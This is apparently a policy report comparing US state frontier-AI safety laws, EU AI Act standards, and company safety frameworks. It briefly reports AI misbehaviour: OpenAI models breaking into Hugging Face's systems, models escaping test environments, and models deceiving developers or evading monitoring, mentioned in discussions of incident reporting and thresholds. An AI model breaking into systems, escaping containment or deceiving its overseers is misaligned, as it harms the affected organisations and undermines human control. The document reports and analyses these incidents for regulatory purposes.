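New York's legislators passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model they had determined posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

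In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators then amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise used California's text for most of the act, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

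The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), lists the same ten topics and accepts a system card in the same way. It repeats California's finding about industry best practice almost word for word. New York thus adopted the companies' practice by way of California, with much less need to study it directly.

New York's law differs from California's in ways that could matter later. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. If frameworks turn out to be vague, that office can act without new legislation. California's SB 53 gave no agency a comparable general power.

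### Illinois and the three laws compared

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as substantially modelled on the other two laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also includes the ten topics, the system-card clause, the 30-day rule and the ban on misleading statements.

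| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
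| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

Lawyers describe the result in opposite ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as "a de facto national compliance standard", since developers offer the same models across the country. The second description fits the documents better, because one framework and one system card could satisfy all three states. But a developer will have to follow the strictest state's rules on deadlines, filings and audits.

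### Reporting incidents

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other serious incidents, California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. CSIS lists Illinois as allowing 15 days, like California, but the bill that legislators sent to the governor allows 72 hours.

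A national developer will therefore have to investigate quickly from January 2027, even though California allows more time. The main effect of California's longer deadline is that its officials may be the last to hear, although most of the major developers are based in the state.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Other incidents count only if the harm is catastrophic, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody reported a death, so California's law may not have required a report. The EU code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches has no equivalent in the three state laws.

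### Who checks the developers?

Legislators in both California and New York considered compulsory audits and dropped them. Wiener's SB 53 did not require audits at first. Legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, CSIS reports. New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, but an amendment removed that requirement before the governor's negotiations began. CSIS attributes the removal to fierce opposition. Both states now require a developer to describe how it uses third parties and how much they were involved with each model.

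Illinois kept the audit requirement, and from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

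The auditor must report any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies examine their financial controls in much the same way.

Illinois legislators told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The SEC used almost the same words in a 1941 rule, before accountants had settled what their standards were. Accountants' current standards are of little use for judging whether a developer properly tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons. The first AI auditors will probably have to work out much of the method themselves, and the companies they audit will be choosing and paying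 them while they do.

An Illinois audit also won't establish whether a framework is good. If a developer promises very little and keeps its promise, the auditor should find that it complied. The audit is more useful against the failures that have occurred with voluntary documents, such as late reports and tests that a company promised but did not publish.

### Why did the lighter bills pass?

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model transparency law that Anthropic proposed. Four measures appear in all nine: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk reduction. The study's main political finding is that the most demanding American proposals failed, while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law.

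The record partly supports this. By mid-2026 SB 1047 had failed, and the RAISE Act had passed only after the governor scaled it back. But New York and Illinois both worked from California's text, so their laws are weak evidence that legislators independently reached the same conclusion. Of the other two state bills, Massachusetts's closely follows California's, and Michigan's requires outside audits and was not close to passing. Illinois is a partial exception because its legislators passed an audit requirement that went beyond what most companies did.

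Overlapping groups of people also shaped these similar rules. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code's transparency chapter and California's expert report. The same few companies commented on each set of rules. CSIS concludes that governments and companies developed the rules together, and that Europe did not simply export its own.

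This makes it difficult to say who copied whom. Anthropic wrote its proposal while state legislators were debating their bills, and meant to influence them. SB 53's findings make clear that it borrowed an industry practice, but companies were writing their voluntary frameworks partly because governments had asked for them at Seoul.

### California reconsiders

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they did and keeps the power to check. The report warns that acting too early could entrench bad policy. It also says that SB 53 "should not be the final chapter" and that California needs better information on incidents and a stronger system for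 evaluating models. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so the report reflects the views of people close to the work in both industry and government.

California has begun to set up independent checks on AI. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models and systems. An analysis prepared for the State Assembly before the bill passed described a new state commission that would publish standards and procedures. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, the bill governed audits that other state laws might call for.

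California has rules for auditors but, unlike Illinois, does not generally require frontier developers to hire one. Setting rules for auditors before requiring developers to hire them may be sensible, since a shortage of assessors helped halt the outside checks on US defence suppliers.

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which models escaped from test environments, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Three months before the order, CSIS had concluded that the idea had lost support.

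The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals:

- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers.
- Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Developers would have to report more incidents and have a verified plan for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
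- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Newsom accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. The same criticism applies to much of SB 53, which Newsom had signed less than 14 months earlier, because the law lets each company set every threshold it has to meet.

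If legislators adopt the first proposal, the state would take control of the text from the companies, as the PCAOB took control of audit standards in 2003. Like the PCAOB, California may have to start from the industry's own text, because a commission that needs standards quickly will find very little else as detailed as the companies' frameworks and the EU code.

The proposals are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on them after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They resemble SB 1047 more than SB 53, so they will be a good test of whether heavier rules fail because industry opposes them or because legislators could point to few real incidents in 2024.

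### Washington's voluntary tests

Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Trump administration has instead tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlining possible limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

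An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so state laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Legislators prepared for both possibilities. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which could help it survive a claim that the state is regulating commerce elsewhere.

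Federal officials became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying a process for releasing such models to the public only after "they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June was much weaker, creating a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

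The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that does this testing, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. None of these companies needs a federal certificate to release a model. But on June 12 the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A developer that knows officials can do this has a strong reason to cooperate with tests it could legally refuse.

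### South Korea and China

South Korea's national AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its duties for the most advanced systems start at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws. Developers of those systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These tasks resemble the contents of a safety framework, but the developer reports to officials instead of publishing a policy. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

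China's binding rules deal mainly with services offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this works much like a permit and gives Chinese officials more control over a launch than SB 53 gives officials in California. The rules focus on what the systems produce, including politically forbidden content, and since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated material. For catastrophic risks, Chinese developers have relied on voluntary pledges such as the one from December 2024.

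## Will ISO certificates and impact assessments become the rule for high-risk AI?

The state laws on frontier models cover a handful of developers. Many more organisations make or use AI that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, reads medical scans or checks claims for public benefits. The EU will make some of their paperwork compulsory from December 2027, though an ISO certificate alone will not be enough. In the United States, Texas gives limited legal protection to companies that follow a recognised framework, and Colorado has repealed a law that offered a similar incentive.

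### What organisations document voluntarily

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. Like ISO 9001, it covers an organisation's procedures, which a private certifier audits. The organisation adopts an AI policy, makes people responsible for it, and assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It then works through a list of 38 controls and explains any it leaves out. Both makers and users of AI can get a certificate, which may cover only one department or product.

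Press releases are a poor guide to how many organisations have been certified. ISO's certificate counts are not much better because, as with ISO 9001, they depend heavily on which certifiers report.

Many American companies use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework instead, or as well. NIST published it in January 2023 and divided risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For a lender, that could mean putting someone in charge of its credit-scoring program, working out whom the program affects, testing it on different groups of borrowers and acting on the results. NIST issues no certificates for the framework, so a company usually assesses itself.

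Some organisations also write an impact assessment before using a system, describing whom it could harm and how they plan to prevent that harm. Buyers send suppliers questionnaires about training data, bias tests and security, but often have no way to check the answers.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with this requirement, because ISO wrote the standard for organisations anywhere, without a request from the Commission.

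The two texts also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider how its AI affects people, but lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk based on its own aims. The AI Act aims to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people a product may affect. It sets requirements for each high-risk system, including requirements for data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. Article 17 also covers tasks that matter mainly to a regulator, such as monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents.

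A software company might have a careful process for approving new products, which an auditor correctly certifies. The company could still sell a credit-scoring program that violates the Act because it keeps too few records for anyone to reconstruct why it rated a borrower badly.

For this reason, the European Commission asked for a separate standard focused on compliance with the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. A certified company has a head start because it can adapt its existing document control, internal audits and staff training.

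### The European standard, EN 18286

The draft of the separate standard, prEN 18286, went out for public consultation on October 30, 2025. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* notes that the drafters redefined "quality" as legal compliance and the protection of people, whereas older quality standards emphasised customer satisfaction.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, after the Commission published its decision on the standard in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) ties the standard to Article 17 and calls it the first in a series that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

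The scope of the presumption is slightly unclear. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the systems themselves. However, in their 2026 amendment to the Act, legislators also wrote of a presumption for the section that contains Article 17, so they seem to have assumed the broader reading.

Even on that reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 has shown only that its quality management system is adequate. It must separately show that its AI system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight, which will be harder until the other standards are ready.

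The Act also does not require a certificate for most of the sensitive uses it lists. Of these, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The maker of a hiring tool can apply EN 18286 itself and declare that it complies. Large customers will probably ask for a certificate anyway, as they asked software sellers for SOC 2 reports.

Standards matter more for AI inside products such as medical devices. A device maker can add the AI procedures to its existing quality system. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. If an AI standard is missing, the manufacturer could have to pay for an outside assessment.

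### How the Commission steers the drafters

The European Commission can influence harmonised standards in several ways, although it does not write them. It described most of these in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission decides what to request from the standards bodies, and it issued its AI request in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The standards bodies must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and public-interest groups. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. Observers attend meetings and explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts.

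The Commission's strongest power is deciding whether to cite the finished standard. The Parliament or a member state can object after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards bodies are late or produce something inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law and the proper procedure. That limit is probably weaker in practice, because the drafters know that the Commission may never cite a standard its officials dislike.

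Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on EU standards for AI. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the committee, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open.

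### Late standards and a later law

The standards were due by August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk duties were to apply, but Euronews (2025) reported that the work had slipped into 2026. EU legislators then postponed the duties with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

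In the preamble, legislators blamed the delay on late standards and guidance, and on national governments that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. They said that keeping the original date would have greatly increased costs. Late standards were therefore only one cause of the delay, since companies in some countries could still have lacked a supervisory authority even if every standard had been finished.

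Harmonised standards are voluntary, but legislators were unwilling to apply the duties before most of the standards existed, so a private committee helped to postpone the law by missing its deadline. The new dates are fixed. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them unless legislators grant another delay.

The amendment also eased some requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Legislators had planned to let the Commission impose a template for monitoring systems after sale, but replaced it with a voluntary one, due by September 2, 2027. They also weakened a duty that already applied to every provider and deployer, who must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

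### What deployers will have to do

Most voluntary AI standards are written with the maker or the whole organisation in mind, but the Act also gives duties to the organisation that uses a particular system. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must, among other things:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- check that the data it enters is relevant and sufficiently representative, if it controls that data
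- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk to people's health, safety or rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they are under its control
- tell employees before using such a system at work, and tell people when one of the listed systems helps make decisions about them.

Voluntary impact assessments record what an organisation expected to happen, so the logs, which can help an inspector find out what happened, are a bigger change than they may seem.

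Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect and what harm it could do. They must also say who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to the national authority.

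A city that uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit will need an impact assessment, and so will a bank that uses AI to score borrowers. A private employer that uses AI to hire generally will not, even though hiring is also listed as a high-risk use.

Legislators probably took this duty from existing law more than from company practice. EU data protection law has required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data since 2018. The 2026 amendment lets a deployer reuse relevant parts of that assessment, and the AI Office will supply a questionnaire. The new assessment may require less thought as it becomes easier to copy old text into the questionnaire.

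### Legal protection in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. Worse results for one group are not enough alone to prove intent. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and up to $200,000 for one it could not.

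The act contains a narrow safe harbour linked to NIST. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised AI risk framework. A company that follows such a framework but never finds the violation does not get this defence. A company that finds the violation through its own testing or a complaint it receives gets the same protection without following any framework.

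Texas thus rewards companies more for looking for problems than for having documentation. Documentation would still help in an investigation, because the attorney general can ask for a system's purpose, training data, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards, and much of this information belongs in a model card.

ISO/IEC 42001 probably counts as another recognised framework, though the act does not name it. Companies that rely on NIST's profile must follow its "most recent version". NIST can therefore change the conditions of the defence by revising the profile, just as the payment card council can change legal duties in Nevada.

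### Colorado changes course

Colorado's 2024 law would have given voluntary frameworks a larger role. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care, and could have shown it by running a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law named ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative.

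Companies never got to test this protection. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, and it was challenged in federal court. The state's attorney general then confirmed the office would not enforce it over the summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so companies have much less need to prove that they took reasonable care. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from governance programmes and impact assessments to notices, explanations after a bad outcome, a right to correct data and human review. A certificate is of little use for these duties, because a person who has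 been turned down wants an answer about their own case.

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's pending lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general must write rules before then. EPIC, a privacy group that favours stronger regulation, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue.

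### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a retailer with shops in Ireland, Texas and Colorado uses a vendor's program to rank job applications. The retailer's file of voluntary documents contains the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and questionnaire answers, the retailer's own NIST self-assessment and impact assessment, and a policy requiring a recruiter to make the final decision. The table assumes that the vendor first sells this version of the program after December 2, 2027.

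| In the file | EU | Texas | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Supporting evidence only; the vendor must meet Article 17 and the requirements for the program itself | May support the vendor's defence, but not the retailer's | Does not replace notices or explanations |
| Questionnaire answers | Not enough; the vendor must supply instructions and declare that the program complies | Useful if the attorney general asks questions | May help the retailer explain a rejection |
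| NIST self-assessment | No legal effect | Supports a defence if an internal review finds the violation | Does not replace notices or explanations |
| Impact assessment | Article 27 does not require one here, but data protection law may | Protects the retailer if its tests uncover a violation that it did not know about | No longer central to the law |
| Recruiter's final decision | The recruiter needs training and real authority to overrule the program | Not required | The retailer may also have to reconsider a rejection on request |

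The EU would require the most additional documentation, including logs, monitoring records and notices to applicants. Colorado would require additional letters to individuals. Texas requires almost no additional documentation from a private employer in advance.

The differences are sharper if the file contains bad news. Suppose the impact assessment found that the program shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, so a woman's chance was 70% of a man's. The retailer would need to check whether the gap had an innocent explanation, such as men and women applying for different jobs.

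If the retailer found no such explanation, the AI Act would probably require it to suspend the program and alert the vendor and the authorities. In Texas, the gap alone would not prove intent, though if the retailer kept using the program after learning of the gap, the attorney general could have an argument for intent. It is also unclear whether a rejected applicant could start an investigation there, because the attorney general's complaint system is for "consumers", and the act excludes people acting "in a commercial or employment context" from that term. In Colorado, rejected women could ask for explanations and in some cases human review, but the new law drops the general duty to prevent the gap. Ordinary employment discrimination law would still apply in both states.

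The retailer should also ask the vendor when it first sold the program. If that was before December 2, 2027, the vendor can keep selling it in the EU without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor. Hiring software can change every few weeks, so how long a program stays exempt will depend on which changes regulators treat as significant.

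## Is it good or bad when the law copies what companies already do?

Legislators who copy a company's practice know that at least one company can follow it. Legislators who wrote other AI laws did not have that assurance. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late, and Colorado's legislators replaced their law before any company had to comply with it. California's SB 53, which copied existing practice, took effect on schedule, three months after Newsom signed it.

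But a workable practice isn't always useful. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme followed a detailed code, yet they cut their toxic emissions no faster than other companies in the industry. When California copied AI companies' safety frameworks into law, the oldest framework was two years old. The best evidence for the frameworks was that three companies had strengthened their safeguards after worrying test results, which doesn't show whether those safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

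### Do slower companies catch up?

Compliance costs little for companies whose practices the law copies. Much of SB 53 codifies what the major developers already claimed to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and Anthropic made a similar point when it endorsed the final bill. But such a law probably changes little of what those companies do, so most of the improvement has to come from competitors that have been slower to adopt these practices.

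The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows an early check. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. By then SB 53 had been in force for five months and the EU's duties had applied for ten months, though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

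| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The institute found that Meta and xAI, like the three leaders, had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models to its framework. Those subjects overlap closely with the EU code's list of risks and SB 53's ten topics, so the new rules are a likely reason for the change.

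However, xAI's overall grade fell to an F. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A law can evidently make a lagging company publish the same kind of document as the leaders without making it adopt their practices.

Mistral's F is harder to interpret. The company had not published a framework, but it had signed the EU code, so it may have sent one only to the AI Office. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, so the graders could not tell whether it had no framework or a confidential one.

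The overall grades also cover matters such as military use, which have little to do with company documents. The framework grades are more relevant here, but five months is a short time to judge a law.

### Can a company still drop a promise?

SB 53 requires companies to publish and explain changes to their frameworks, but this has not kept them from weakening their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

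It is hard to say whether the laws contributed to this retreat. A promise to pause is riskier once the attorney general can sue over it, so a cautious lawyer might advise removing it. But competition is an equally plausible reason, and some of the companies cited it.

The public can at least see some of the changes companies make to their safety policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company had changed its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. However, Anthropic had published revised policies before SB 53 existed, so the law is only partly responsible for this disclosure.

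Anthropic also keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and it kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law. SB 53's duty to follow a framework and justify changes within 30 days probably applies only to the compliance document. The pause commitment that the Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore was in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

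A company with two documents can therefore withdraw its more ambitious promises much as it could before, although deception law still covers what it tells the public. The separation also has a benefit, because companies would probably publish fewer ambitions if all of them became enforceable.

### Methods that are still changing

Another objection is that legislators may write into law a method that researchers are about to abandon. The tests behind the companies' documents become outdated quickly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that by August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress.

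Experts can also disagree about what the results mean. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered Anthropic's previous report, had objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

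Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simpler case in which a good result in one setting did not carry over to another. Anthropic let Claude run a small vending business in its office, and the business lost money. Months later the company tried again with better models and closer oversight, and the business did much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An accurate report on the second office trial could still have misled the newspaper.

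Gardhouse and colleagues argue that EU legislators wrote the AI Act for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. An AI agent, which plans and acts over many steps with little supervision, has neither. A document that a company writes once, at release, will probably be less informative about an agent than about a program that sorts job applications.

SB 53 is less exposed to this objection because it leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Legislators did write one technical detail into the law, the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and it had already run into problems by the end of the law's first year.

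### What the 10^26 threshold misses

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

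SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and its revenue then determines whether it has the heavier duties of a large developer. Kaplan wrote only "most", so some models could be above the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed from the wording and from outside estimates that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations.

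The disclosure matters more for individual models. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a model above the threshold, and its incident rules also concern such models. Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses better methods to train a more capable and more dangerous one with 6 × 10^25. The developer must publish a report on the first model, but any system card for the second is voluntary.

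Outsiders can't easily check which models the law covers, because coverage depends on training compute and developers usually keep the true figures secret. Brookings wrote that no existing model met the threshold, which it said was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI's estimates put three models above the threshold by May 2026. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

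Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His claim about the incident is hard to verify because the models involved were OpenAI's, and he said Anthropic does not have other developers' training data. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident might have excluded the break-in anyway.

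Anthropic called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, an equally capable one would take about 6.7 × 10^25 in 2027 and fall outside the current law. With a threshold of 10^25, models of that ability would remain covered through 2028, two years longer.

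Fixed thresholds also end up covering too many models, because companies keep buying more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI also warns that regulators will have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time. A regulator could therefore have to read reports on many unremarkable models while an efficient but dangerous one stayed below the threshold.

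No other single measure of training is an obvious replacement. Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The later stages of training caused the difference in scores. Anthropic proposes judging models by their final abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. These are better measures of danger, but regulators would need someone to run the tests and would have to trust the results.

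A sensible compromise is to use computing power only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to select models for closer examination, while updating the threshold and adding other measures. The EU's approach is close to this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, but the provider can dispute that, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

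### Rules that suit large companies

Copying company practice into law may favour large developers, who had better access than others to the drafters of the EU code. In the American state laws, however, the main duties cover only the largest developers, which Brookings estimates at between five and eight companies in California. The usual complaint that big companies welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford therefore fits those laws poorly.

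Smaller companies may still feel some pressure. Brookings predicts that buyers and investors will come to expect safety reports, much as software customers did with SOC 2 reports, and some venture investors worry about the cost to the companies they fund. A company might also limit its revenue or training runs to stay below the thresholds. But a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue has much lighter duties than Google, so the rules arguably require too little of small developers.

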